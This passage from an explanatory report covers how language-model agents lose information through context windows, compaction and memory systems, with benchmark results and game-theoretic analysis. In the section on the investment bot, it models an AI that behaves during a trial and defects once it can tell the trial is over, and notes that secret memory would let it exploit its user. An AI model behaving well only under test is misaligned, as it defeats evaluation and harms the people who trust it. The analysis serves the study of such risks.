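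Retrieval moves the record to a store outside the window. In *AtomMem* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a query and gets back the six stored entries most similar to it. It also sees a scratchpad entry at every step. Two histories with different stores belong to the same information set as long as the same text reaches the window. Unlike with a sliding window, the agent can recover forgotten information by searching the store, but it needs a reason to search and a good query. As Du points out, if a user asks why "that" crashed, the agent needs the log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question at all.

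The agent can also keep notes in files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, edit and delete files that outlast the window. An automatic instruction tells Claude to read these files first and to assume that the window may be reset at any time. Piccione and Rubinstein excluded written notes, but the theory can include them by treating writing as another action in the tree. By reading its notes, the agent can distinguish histories it would otherwise confuse, but it forgets whatever it didn't write down. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compacts by default when the window is 90% full. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect can warn the model to save notes before compacting.

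Notes matter most when work continues in a new session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session of Claude Code, its coding agent, starts with a fresh context window. Two sessions that open with the same request and instructions therefore start in the same information set. If both belong to one project, the agent is absentminded, because one course of events passes through that set twice. Du describes a debugging assistant that comes back on Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

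The project's files can also serve as memory, since an agent that reads the code can see its earlier changes. But a failed fix that the agent has undone may leave no trace in those files. Anthropic recommends that the agent create a progress log in the first session, then read it at the start of each later session and update it before the session ends.

### Many copies as one forgetful player

Several copies of one model can work at the same time without seeing each other's context windows. Tewolde and colleagues suggest treating these copies as a single agent with imperfect recall. The copies may run on different machines or serve different users, and some may be simulations used to check how the agent will behave later.

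If two copies have different texts in their context windows, the player knows something at one that it has forgotten at the other. If their texts are identical, both copies are in the same information set and the player is absentminded. This holds even though the copies act simultaneously. No copy sees what the others do, so the tree can list their actions in any order.

Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content on many phones and wants to find out what works. The phones are out of contact for a day, so they can't coordinate. Suppose there are ten phones and two kinds of content, and the system learns something only if each kind appears on at least one phone. Without randomness, all ten copies make the same choice and the system learns nothing. If each copy tosses its own coin, the system succeeds with probability

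1 − 2 · (½)¹⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

A single coin toss shared by all ten copies would be useless, for the same reason that a mixed strategy doesn't help the patient at the medicine cabinet. But if each copy had its phone's serial number in its context window, odd-numbered phones could show one kind and even-numbered phones the other, without any randomness.

A single player also needs a single payoff. Copies that negotiate for rival customers don't share one, so it makes more sense to treat them as separate players. The one-player model best fits the problem of a developer who chooses one policy for all the copies and cares about their combined results. That developer's best policy is the ex ante optimal one.

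### A coding agent with a 50-step window

Suppose a coding agent sees only the task and its last 50 steps. A bug has four possible fixes, exactly one of which works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. At step 5 the agent tries a fix that the user picked at random from the four, and it fails. The agent undoes it in steps 6 to 9 and spends the next 50 steps on routine checks. It can then try another fix at step 60. If that fails too, the agent repeats the same routine, with further attempts at steps 115 and 170.

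At step 60, the window contains steps 10 to 59. The failed fix is no longer in the window, and the remaining text is the same whichever of the four fixes it was. The agent therefore has imperfect recall, and in a quarter of runs it will try the failed fix again. At step 115, the window contains steps 65 to 114, which look exactly like steps 10 to 59. The window at step 170 looks the same too, so the agent is also absentminded. If it doesn't randomise, it tries the same fix all three times.

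If the harness now adds the current step number to each prompt, the texts at steps 60, 115 and 170 differ, and the agent is no longer absentminded. It can plan to try fix 1, then fix 2, then fix 3. But it still can't tell which fix failed at step 5, so it may waste one of its three attempts repeating that fix.

A list of failed fixes solves this problem:

| What the agent sees besides the task and its last 50 steps | Best plan for steps 60, 115 and 170 | Chance of fixing the bug |
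|---|---|---|
| nothing, and it can't randomise | the same fix each time | ¼ = 25% |
| nothing | a random fix each time | 1 − (¾)³ ≈ 58% |
| the step number | three different fixes | ¾ = 75% |
| a list of failed fixes | a fix that isn't on the list | 100% |

Even with the list, the agent doesn't have perfect recall, because it can't recover everything else from steps 1 to 9. In this case, it still does as well as it would with perfect recall.

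The example depends on the user choosing which fix to try first. If the agent had always started with fix 1, it could have worked out what it had tried from its plan and the step number alone.

Some models get a rough indication of how far into a task they are. After each tool call, Anthropic's interface sends Claude Sonnet 5 a message showing how much of its context window it has used. Compaction frees up space, so the same figure can appear at different points in the task. Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't receive these messages.

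### Are large windows enough?

Tewolde and colleagues begin with the obvious objection that designers of AI agents usually have plenty of reliable memory available, so perfect recall seems a natural assumption. Context windows have also become very large. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both have 1-million-token windows, and OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Google's *Long context* lists 1 million or more for many Gemini models. A harness can easily save a complete log of events.

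The objection is correct for a task that fits in the context window. An agent that sees its full transcript has perfect recall, and the standard theory applies. But long tasks still outgrow these windows. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, a 1-million-token window is full after 200 steps.

Developers also have reasons to shorten the text long before the window is full. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, Anthropic's default setting starts to delete tool results after 20 steps. One reason to shorten the text early is cost, since the model processes all of it again at every step. GPT-6 Astra charges $1 per million tokens for recently processed text, and twice as much when the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A step with 800,000 such tokens therefore costs $1.60, and a step with 100,000 costs 10 cents.

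Cheap storage helps only if the right part gets back into the window. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, consider an agent that reads *N* unrelated records of *k* bits each but can keep only *B* bits in its prompt. It then learns which record it has to reproduce. If it can't look anything up, it succeeds with probability at most

*B*/(*Nk*) + 1/*k*.

With 100 records of 1,000 bits and room for ten of them, this is 10.1%. An agent that can fetch any record exactly always succeeds if its prompt has room for a short label for every record and one full record. A complete log with good labels therefore comes close to perfect recall for a single agent, though using it takes extra steps. It works less well when nothing in the prompt suggests that there is something to look up.

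The theory of imperfect recall will remain relevant in two cases, however large context windows become. First, a larger window doesn't help copies that can't communicate. The copy on each of the ten phones could have a window of 10 million tokens and still have no information about what the other nine phones were showing. Second, developers may want an agent to forget something, for example to protect someone's privacy.

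### Where the theory fits badly

The theory assumes that an agent can use everything that distinguishes one information set from another, but language models often misread or overlook text in their context window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the text gets longer, and Du notes that models find information in the middle of a long text less reliably than at either end. Xu and colleagues found that models can't reliably tell how long each part of a prompt is, even though the length can be counted from the text. A model may therefore behave as if it had forgotten something that is still in its context window.

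This undermines one of the theory's simplest results, that an agent can't lose by remembering more because it can ignore the extra information. A model can't always ignore it. *Organize then Retrieve* (Hsu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs in which the model sees its full history with runs in which it sees organised notes. It separates tasks the model solves only with the full history, because the notes have lost something, from tasks it solves only with the notes, because the full history interfered. An ideal reasoner would have no tasks in the second group, except by luck.

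Language models also don't compute optimal plans. They follow whatever policy training has produced. Huo and colleagues gave a small model tools to store, read, update and delete memories. It averaged 50.3% across a set of question-answering and web tasks before any training with these tools, and 58.8% after. A better policy was therefore available with the same tools from the start, but the model didn't follow it until it was trained to.

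The theory also applies to training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results and gradually adjusts its probabilities, much like the hill-climbing methods for forgetful agents. Tewolde and colleagues note that their results on CDT equilibria are also relevant to learning processes that converge to such equilibria. Training a model fits the theory only loosely, because an adjustment for one text also changes the model's behaviour on similar texts. But training still has to respect the information sets. When Xu and colleagues train a model to manage its own context, they evaluate each word it produced against the text it could see at the time. If they used the complete transcript instead, they would be training a policy for an agent that forgets nothing.

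Summaries cause a different problem, because an agent that writes its own summaries partly determines its later information sets. Treating the summary as an action solves this formally, but the agent then has to coordinate what it writes with how it later reads it. For example, an agent might learn that fix A or fix B is needed, each with probability ½, but be able to pass on only one symbol, 0 or 1, before choosing a fix after compaction. If it writes 0 for A and 1 for B, and chooses accordingly, it always succeeds. If it always writes 0 and always chooses A, it succeeds only half the time, but this plan is still an EDT equilibrium because the agent can't improve by changing its behaviour at any one information set. Writing 1 wouldn't change its later choice, and it can't learn which fix is needed from a symbol that is always 0.

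Models write summaries in ordinary language, so the writer and reader already share a code and are unlikely to end up in this situation. A more likely problem is that the writer says "use the second approach" when the reader can no longer see the list of approaches. Anthropic tells Claude in its prompt that "another instance of yourself" may have to continue from the summary. Developers can also have a cheaper model write the summary, which makes the agent a team of two different models.

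A summary can also be false. In the theory, an agent can lose information, but its information set always contains the true history. This still holds if the agent treats a summary as text that several histories could have produced, including some in which the summary is wrong. But Anthropic describes Claude as continuing from a summary as if it were the original conversation, and an agent that does this may rule out the true history. Du warns that a single bad entry in an agent's memory can affect its decisions for many steps.

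### Results that still hold

Some results assume only that a model gives the same probabilities whenever it sees the same text, so they apply to any model, however well or badly it reads and plans. If the coding agent sees only the task and its last 50 steps, no model can fix the bug in more than 58% of runs, because the best behavioural strategy achieves 58%. Reaching that figure requires randomness, so an agent that always picks its most probable reply will do worse.

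The hardness results also hold, but they apply to the developer. Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent, or the best choice of what it should keep, is NP-hard whether or not the agent itself tries to do so. These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems may be much easier.

Results about what an agent will want or believe are less certain to hold for a language model. The driver's wish to change his plan, and the choice between thirding and halving, depend on reasoning that a model may not carry out. Equilibria show where planning or training could get stuck, but they don't predict what a given model will do. The value of recall is a ratio that compares the best plan with memory to the best plan without it, and a real model may not follow either one. Restoring its memory can therefore help more or less than the ratio suggests, or even make it perform worse.

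## What language models lose in long tasks

A language-model agent can fail in a long task because the information it needs is no longer in its context window, or because the model doesn't use information that is still there. Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday never to email a certain client, and the agent emails that client on Friday. If compaction removed the instruction, the agent has imperfect recall, and no other model could have known about the instruction from the same text. If the instruction is still in the window, the agent has perfect recall in the formal sense, and a model that used its context better would have followed the instruction.

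Fuller notes can keep information from getting lost, but they also give the model more text in which to overlook it. A low score on a long task doesn't show whether the information was lost or overlooked. One way to find out is to ask the model the same question twice, once with the full history and once with only the relevant facts. If it fails with the full history but succeeds with only the facts, it had the information and didn't use it.

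Benchmarks also detect different failures. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes that long-context tests measure how well a model reads a text it is given, not whether an agent writes down the right information and finds it later.

### Logs that fit in the window

Guo and Guo use permission logs to make this comparison. Each log is a numbered list of events in which various offices grant, withdraw or reconfirm a program's right to write to a database. Some grants expire, and the operations console can't overrule the security office. Group memberships and maintenance windows also affect the answer, and many lines are irrelevant. The prompt includes the rules, and the model has to decide whether a given program may currently write to a given database.

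The logs come in pairs that differ only in the order of the deciding events or in one field. For example, one log contains "grant, withdraw, reconfirm" and the other contains "grant, reconfirm, withdraw", so the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. A model that only counts grants and withdrawals gives the same answer to both and is right half the time.

A log of 256 events takes only about 7,000 tokens, and one of 1,024 events about 27,000. The models are given every line, so they have perfect recall. Guo and Guo also replaced the log with its current state, a list of the permissions and memberships now in force. This list removes the need to work out which events still count, but it doesn't contain the answer itself.

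| Model | Full log, 8 or 16 events | Full log, 256 events | Full log, 1,024 events | Current state after 256 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 48% | not tested | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 55% | not tested | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | not tested | 72% | 55% | 95% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 92% | 87% | 52% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning model) | not tested | 95% | 87% | 99% |

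At 256 events, the two smallest models do no better than guessing when given the log, although they answer most questions correctly when given the state. The gap in accuracy comes from information that they had but didn't use. QwQ-32B's accuracy falls at 1,024 events partly because 25 of its 200 attempts ended without a decision, but it would have scored only about 65% even if all 25 had been correct.

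In tests on three small models, errors didn't clearly depend on whether the deciding event was near the end of the log or far back, so they don't look like ordinary forgetting. Extra events about other programs caused more errors than extra events about the program in question, perhaps because the model confuses one program with another. When Guo and Guo gave Qwen2.5-14B both the current state and the full log of 256 events, its accuracy fell from 85% to 67%.

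Stronger models can handle longer logs before they fail. Guo and Guo define a model's horizon as the shortest log at which the model scores at least ten percentage points higher from the state than from the log. For most of the larger models they tested, the horizon is 256 events or fewer. For gpt-oss-120b it is around 1,024, where the score from the state was 12 points higher in one run and 9 in another. The result was clearer on a second task, which asked whether a shipment may leave a dock. The same model scored 98% on logs of 256 events and 72% on logs of 1,024, but 100% from the state at 1,024 events.

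The experiment shows that the longest log a model can handle can be far shorter than its context window. All of these readers are open models, and none is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. The strongest models would probably handle longer logs, but the experiment doesn't show how much longer.

### When the model keeps its own record

Guo and Guo then replaced the full log with a ledger of the current state, which Qwen2.5-14B had to maintain itself. Each time, the model saw its ledger and the next 16 events, then rewrote the ledger in at most 256 tokens without knowing what the question would be. Its answers were 66% correct after 32 events and 50% correct after 256.

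The model deleted ledger entries that it treated as inactive, and they did not reappear in later ledgers. Only 8 of the 80 final ledgers mentioned the program and database in the question. Lack of space wasn't the main problem, since the final ledgers averaged 171 tokens.

The same model understood the individual events almost perfectly. When it saw one line at a time and had to fill in a form with the type of event, the program, the database and so on, it made one mistake in 35,744 lines. Guo and Guo used these forms to find out which part of the job goes wrong:

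| Who updates the record after each event | Accuracy after 256 events |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites a free-text ledger | 50% |
| The model rewrites a table, using the completed forms | 59% |
| The model changes single table entries but can't delete any | 70% |
| Ordinary code applies the rules to the completed forms | 80% |

In every row, Qwen2.5-14B answers the final question from the resulting record. Preventing deletion recovers part of the loss. Most of the remaining gap between the model and the code comes from wrong entries, since the model can read an event correctly and still misapply the rules.

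Few experiments compare an agent with the best possible agent that has the same amount of memory, but a simpler version of this one comes close. It involves only a few programs and databases, so a complete record after 256 events takes about 83 tokens. The model had room for 256 tokens and used about 80, but only 11 of 80 ledgers mentioned the right pair. It answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% when it was given the complete record. In the terms used for finite-memory controllers, the model had enough memory states but a bad update rule.

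A memory that really is too small causes a different and more predictable loss. Guo and Guo built a store that follows the rules exactly but can hold only a fixed number of records. With room for 32 records, Qwen2.5-14B did as well as with an unlimited store, but with room for 8 or 16, its accuracy was close to chance. In a controlled version of this test, they calculated in advance how often the missing records would lead to a wrong answer, and had to measure only how well each model read a complete record. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average.

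Keeping a good record also takes many tokens. The method with the forms calls the model once for every event, which takes about 117,000 tokens for a log of 256 events. Reading the whole log once takes about 7,000 tokens, and answering a question from the finished record takes about 740. Compared with rereading the log for each question, the record therefore saves tokens after about 19 questions, or after two if the provider can reuse the instructions that all the calls share.

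### Why keeping relevant lines isn't enough

An agent can keep some of the original lines instead of a record of the current state, but it can lose the answer if it ignores their order.

Suppose a log contains five events about the same program and database, and the memory has room for only one. In version A, the events are grant, withdraw, reconfirm, withdraw, reconfirm. In version B, the last two are swapped, so the log ends with a withdrawal. The memory keeps one of the two withdrawals at random, together with its position. Half the time it keeps the withdrawal in second place, which appears in both versions, so the reader has to guess between them. Otherwise it keeps the one in fourth or fifth place, which reveals the version. The reader gets the version wrong a quarter of the time.

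No rule that ignores order can do better on this pair, because the lower bound of ½ − *b*/(*m* − 1) is ½ − ¼ = ¼ when the memory keeps one event out of five. With 65 events and room for two, the bound rises to 47%. Guo and Guo tested three simple rules at this length: keyword search, a random choice among the lines about the right pair, and a preference for withdrawals. All three led to the wrong answer 48% to 50% of the time.

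Keeping the latest lines solves this problem but can discard a decision that is still in effect. Suppose the security office makes a decision, and the operations console then issues several orders that have no effect because the console ranks below the office. A memory with room for two lines will keep the last two orders and lose the decision. In tests of this kind, keeping the latest lines about the right pair led to errors half the time. Choosing the right line to keep requires applying the rules as each event arrives, which already amounts to tracking the state.

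### What compaction costs

In Guo and Guo's experiments, the model only has to answer a question. Kang and colleagues tested how compaction affects agents that act, using 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like payments, music and notes. Their agent ran on gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It completed 56.0% of the tasks with its full history, 43.5% when the same model summarised the history under a general instruction, and 45.8% when the oldest steps were dropped instead.

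ACON revises the instruction for writing summaries. It collects tasks that the agent completes with the full history but fails with a summary, uses a language model to identify what the summary left out, and changes the instruction to keep that information. In a second round, it uses successful runs to find the kinds of detail that the agent never used, and changes the instruction to omit them. With the revised instruction, the agent completed 56.5% of the tasks, and its longest prompt shrank from about 9,900 tokens to 7,300 on average.

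Good compaction doesn't seem to lower the agent's success rate on average, but it may do so on hard tasks. With compaction, the agent completed three more easy tasks, four more of medium difficulty and six fewer hard ones than with the full history, and its success rate on the 63 hard tasks fell from 39.7% to 30.2%. Chance may explain some of this difference, but every form of compaction that Kang and colleagues tried did worse than the full history on the hard tasks, which also tend to be the longest and so need the most compaction.

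With a smaller model writing the summaries, the cost per task fell modestly, from 33 cents to 29. In a separate test with a small model as the agent, the median time per task rose from 73 seconds to 88 because writing a summary takes time.

A summary can also help by removing text that would distract the model. Kang and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters to imitate gpt-4.1. It completed 25.6% of the tasks with full histories and 33.9% with ACON's summaries. A weak model may gain more from shorter text than it loses from the missing details.

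### Training a model to use a small memory

Li and colleagues designed their memory method, CoEM, to keep evidence whose relevance becomes clear only later. A model using CoEM reads a collection of documents in chunks of 5,000 tokens and carries 1,024 tokens of memory from one chunk to the next. Of these, 256 are reserved for exact excerpts whose value is still unclear. After each chunk, the model can turn an excerpt into a short fact, keep it for later, or discard it. It learns to make these choices by reinforcement learning. A small separate model checks each new fact against its source.

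The questions require facts from several documents, which Li and colleagues hid among as many as 6,400. They scored each answer by how far its words overlap with those of the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on HotpotQA, one of three sets of questions:

| Method | 50 documents | 1,600 documents | 6,400 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in the window | 86.2 | 71.8 | too long |
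| ReMemR1, an earlier memory method | 88.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 |
| CoEM | 90.1 | 89.3 | 89.1 |

The excerpts seem to work as intended. In another test, Li and colleagues placed 128 chunks of text between a piece of evidence and the passage that shows why it matters. A smaller model using CoEM scored 74.5, about 25 points more than it did with any other memory method.

An agent with 1,024 tokens of memory can beat one that sees everything, but a small memory is no advantage in itself, at least with 800 documents. The memory agents had trained on 32,768 questions, while the model that read all the documents was a general-purpose one. With 800 documents, learning to manage the memory raised the smaller model's score using CoEM from 67.5 to 85.5. Without that training, it scored lower than the 71.6 it got by reading all the documents at once.

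CoEM also has an easier task than Guo and Guo's ledger, because it is given the question at the start and can evaluate each passage against it. It is slow, with the smaller model taking about nine minutes per question on 6,400 documents, though two of the three other memory methods took longer.

### Letting the agent manage its own window

Summaries and small memories permanently discard text. VISTA, a system by Xu and colleagues, instead lets the agent move text out of its context window and get it back. It divides the window into blocks and shows the model a table with each block's size and age and the space remaining. Without special training, the model can replace a block with a short label and later read an exact copy of the original.

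LOCA-Bench has 75 tasks in which an agent has to work through large amounts of material such as emails and spreadsheets. Gemini-3-Flash, with its context window limited to 128,000 tokens, completed 17 tasks in a plain harness, 32 in Claude Code's harness and 38 with VISTA. The average cost per task was $1.26 in the plain harness, $1.05 in Claude Code's and $0.93 with VISTA. When each task had much less material, the plain harness did almost as well as VISTA (84.0% against 86.7%), so VISTA's benefit depends on how full the window is.

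When Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the system, knowing what to archive mattered more on these tasks than being able to recover it. The agent completed 34 tasks without the ability to read archived blocks, but only 28 without the table, even though it could still archive and read blocks. Without the table, it archived text 255 times and went back to it 57 times. With the table, it archived text 69 times and went back to it 105 times.

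On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, recovery mattered more than the table. Accuracy fell from 58.0% to 50.0% without the table and to 43.3% without recovery. An agent answering such a question may need the exact wording of something it found much earlier.

### Memory over months of work

Older benchmarks test long-term memory with direct questions about past conversations, and current systems answer nearly all of these correctly. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports a score of 95.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on LongMemEval, whose conversations run to about 115,000 tokens.

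A direct question makes remembering easier because it signals that there is something to look up. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) removes this hint. In one of its tasks, a user asks the agent to order a small latte for pickup and adds that she is out early. She doesn't name a café, but months ago she mentioned that she goes to Blue Bottle when she is out early.

The benchmark contains 600 such tasks for three invented users, each with about 500,000 tokens of past messages. Rathi and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, passed it twice with the relevant messages and failed it twice without them. They then tested three models, each with its harness's built-in memory and with several separate memory systems. The costs are totals for all 600 tasks and include processing the old messages.

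| Model and harness | Built-in memory | Best separate memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna in Hermes | 65.7% ($61) | 70.7% ($96) |
| MiniMax M3 in Hermes | 26.5% ($107) | 47.8% ($148) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 26.3% ($1,133) | 35.8% ($1,566) |

GPT-5.6-Luna can do these tasks when the right messages are in its context window, so memory probably accounts for most of the 29% that it still fails. Some of these failures don't fit neatly into either category. If a fact is in the agent's store but not in its window, the agent has imperfect recall when it acts, but only because its policy didn't search for a fact it could have recovered.

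The table is a poor guide to which model is best. Rathi and colleagues selected tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could do, which may put the other two at a disadvantage, and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in a different harness. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models than the ones in the table.

The researchers work for Mem0, a company whose memory system came first with two of the three models. On Guo and Guo's logs, two smaller models using Mem0's software were right only 46% and 55% of the time. The contrast probably reflects the tasks. An agent can use the remark about Blue Bottle as soon as it finds it, but when it finds an old grant, it also has to know whether anyone has since withdrawn it. Mem0 searches for the memories most similar to the request and doesn't favour the latest ones.

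Agents do much worse when many steps depend on one another. MemoryArena gives them chains of linked tasks in shopping, travel, search, mathematics and physics. *Leto* (2026) presents a memory system that completed 18.3% of the chains, more than any other system in the comparison. The system's advantage over an agent without memory grew from 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase in a shopping chain to 7.3 at the sixth.

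An agent can score low on whole chains without having a very bad memory. If it gets each of six steps right with probability 75%, independently of the others, it completes only 0.75⁶, or about 18%, of its chains. MemoryArena also doesn't check, as DolphinBench does, that an agent with the right information can complete every task, so some failures may have nothing to do with memory.

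## When remembering more makes outcomes worse

An agent that acts alone and plans optimally never does worse by remembering more, but it can do worse when other people or agents respond to its memory. They may refuse to deal with it because of what it will be able to remember, and promising to ignore the information won't change their minds.

### A bot that remembers its free trial

Berker and colleagues illustrate this with an investment bot. Alice has a little money and can either use the bot or walk away. If she uses it, it starts with a free trial. If it misbehaves in the trial, the deal ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it behaves, it gets access to her money, and can then invest it for her or run off with it. If walking away is worth 0.1 to Alice, the payoffs are:

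| What happens | Bot | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| The bot misbehaves in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| The bot behaves in the trial, then takes the money | 3 | 0 |
| The bot behaves both times | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the bot can't tell the trial from the real thing, so it behaves with the same probability *p* each time. If Alice uses it, its expected payoff is

2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*²,

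which is highest at *p* = 1. If it always behaves, half of its decisions are in the trial, so misbehaving once would be worth only ½·0 + ½·3 = 1.5, less than the 2 it gets by behaving. Alice's expected payoff from using the bot is *p*² + 0.2(1 − *p*). This is never below 0.19, so she uses it, and they get 2 and 1.

Now suppose the bot remembers whether the trial is over. Its best plan is to behave in the trial and then take the money. Alice can work this out, so she walks away. The bot gets 0 instead of 2, and Alice gets 0.1 instead of 1. The bot's value of recall is therefore 0 ÷ 2 = 0.

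The bot could still behave both times, but once it has the money it has no reason to, so Alice doesn't expect it to. The bot loses because Alice knows about its memory. If it gained the memory secretly, Alice would still use the bot, and it would get 3. If she were unsure, she would use the bot as long as she thought there was more than a 10% chance that it couldn't remember.

Forgetting wouldn't fully restrain the bot if taking the money were worth more than 4. Misbehaving once would then be worth more than 2 on average, so the bot would sometimes try it. Adding trials raises this threshold. With nine trials that the bot can't tell from the real thing, only a tenth of its decisions involve real money, so it always behaves unless taking the money is worth more than 20. Similarly, an AI system that can't tell a test from real use can't save its bad behaviour for real use.

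### Choosing to forget

If remembering less can make an agent more trustworthy, the agent may want to give up some of its memory. Schlegel and Sun model this as a pill that a player can take once during a game, while the other players watch. The pill merges some of the player's information sets but doesn't change the payoffs, and the player remembers having taken it.

In one of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, a customer visits a pharmacy on two consecutive days. Each day he wants one dose of a medicine and will pay at most *v* for it. The pharmacist knows only that *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

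If she remembers him, she charges 0.3 on the first day. If he buys, she knows he can afford more and charges 0.6 on the second day. Otherwise she charges 0.3 again. He therefore buys on the first day only if *v* is at least 0.6, because with a lower *v* he does just as well by waiting. Her average income is

0.4·(0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3·0.3 = 0.45.

If she forgets him overnight, she charges 0.5 on both days. He has no reason to hide what he would pay, so he buys on both days if *v* is at least 0.5. Her average income rises to ½·(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Unlike Alice, the customer is worse off when the other side forgets, because his average gain (what he would have paid minus what he did pay) falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

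The pharmacist would do even better if she only pretended to forget. She could charge 0.5 on the first day, then on the second day charge 0.5 again if the customer bought and 0.25 if he didn't, earning about 0.56 on average. But a customer who suspects this again has a reason to hold back on the first day. To earn the average of 0.5 that forgetting brings, she has to convince him that she does forget.

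Sometimes forgetting helps only if a whole group does it. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts a different business every day. Each owner offers a high or a low payment, and the gang accepts it or kills the owner. Even a gang that only wants money has a reason to kill anyone who offers little, because later owners will hear about it and pay more. If only one owner forgets the earlier murders, the gang still has this reason, because the other owners remember. But if all the owners forget, and the gang knows it, killing no longer brings in higher payments. There is then an equilibrium in which every owner offers little and the gang accepts.

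### Ideas that a buyer has to see first

Forgetting could also help people sell information. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer has to see an idea to know what it is worth, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing to a buyer, and the seller wants 60. Without seeing the idea, the buyer expects it to be worth 50 and refuses. The seller won't show it first, because the buyer could then use it for free.

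In Schlegel and Sun's solution, the buyer pays an intermediary in advance and then inspects the idea. A buyer who doesn't want it gets the money back only after forgetting it. The buyer then has no reason to lie, because pretending that a good idea is worthless would save 60 but lose an idea worth 100. The sale therefore goes ahead whenever the idea is good, and on average the seller earns 30 and the buyer gains 20. The buyer can also require the seller to forget a purchased idea, so that nobody else can buy it.

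People can't forget on demand, so they rely on patents, which make the idea public, or on non-disclosure agreements, which are expensive to monitor and enforce. An AI agent could inspect the idea in a separate session, report only whether it is worth the price, and then lose all record of it. Stephenson and colleagues proposed such agreements for AI agents in 2025, although Schlegel and Sun note that ensuring compliance and preventing leaks remain hard.

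The same approach can protect private data. An AI assistant could read all of someone's email while she is on holiday, forward only the urgent messages and delete everything else it has learned. She can get help without anyone keeping a record of her private conversations.

### What makes the promise credible

A program that is supposed to delete something could keep a hidden copy. To prevent this, Schlegel and Sun propose using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor where nobody outside, including whoever runs the computer, can read the data or change the program while it runs. The hardware can also produce a cryptographic proof of which program is running, which is called remote attestation. Before handing over an idea, the seller can therefore check that the program deletes it afterwards. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, this protection slows processing by no more than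 7%, so it is practical for language models.

The protection isn't perfect. Researchers have attacked such environments by measuring the timing of memory operations or watching which parts of memory a program uses. The agent's answer can also leak information. A page of reasons might contain the whole idea, whereas a plain yes or no gives away very little about it. Schlegel and Sun suggest that several copies of a model could check one another's reasoning for leaks.

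Remote attestation also covers only what happens inside the sealed environment. A pharmacist could prove that her pricing program forgets every customer overnight, but her payment system might still have a list of their purchases. Customers would need assurance that the program can't consult that list the next morning.

### Longer records and less cooperation

More memory can also make language models cooperate less when nobody is reacting to the memory itself. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play repeated games with each other. In the Public Goods Game, three players each receive one point per round and either keep it or contribute it. The contributed points grow by half, and all three players share the result equally. A player who contributes gets back only half a point, but the other two gain half a point each. Each player ends the round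 with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does.

The other three games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game, have two players and also tempt them away from the outcome that is best for both. Liu and colleagues told the models to maximize their long-run total and said that another round would follow with probability 99%. Games could last up to 500 rounds. They let the players see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and ran each version three times.

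They tested seven models, which makes 28 combinations of model and game. In 18 of these, players cooperated less as the record grew. In the other ten, they cooperated at least 90% of the time whenever they could see two or more rounds. The table gives some of the results:

| Model and game | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
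| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 18 combinations include small declines, such as Mistral-7B's in the Trust Game. Some memory is useful, since players who see no record can't reward or punish each other. Averaged over all 28 combinations, players cooperated 23% of the time when they saw no record, 77% when they saw two rounds and 50% when they saw 80.

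The investment bot's memory gives it a better option than behaving well, so Alice can no longer trust it. That explanation doesn't apply to the Public Goods Game, where a player who stops contributing gains half a point once but loses half a point in every later round if the others stop too. With nearly 100 more rounds to come on average, the losses would far exceed the gain. If all players contribute as long as everyone contributed in the last round, none of them has a reason to stop. Players who can see 80 rounds can follow the same rule and ignore the other 79. Good reasoners could therefore cooperate just as well with a long record as with a short one.

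The players also weren't responding to how much the others could remember, since the prompt told each player how many past rounds it could see but not how many the others could. When Liu and colleagues paired two copies of a model in the Trust Game, one that saw two past rounds and one that saw 80, the copy with the longer record cooperated less. The gap was 10 to 28 percentage points across the five models tested. Results in the Public Goods Game were less consistent. Groups of Llama-4-Scout that mixed the two record lengths cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups with only short records (83%) or only long ones (46%).

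### What the long record does

A long record contains more text and usually more old defections. To find out which matters, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced most of it with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. These are the rates of cooperation in the Trust Game:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 2 real, 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 32% | 97% |
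| Llama-4-Scout | 2% | 12% | 88% |
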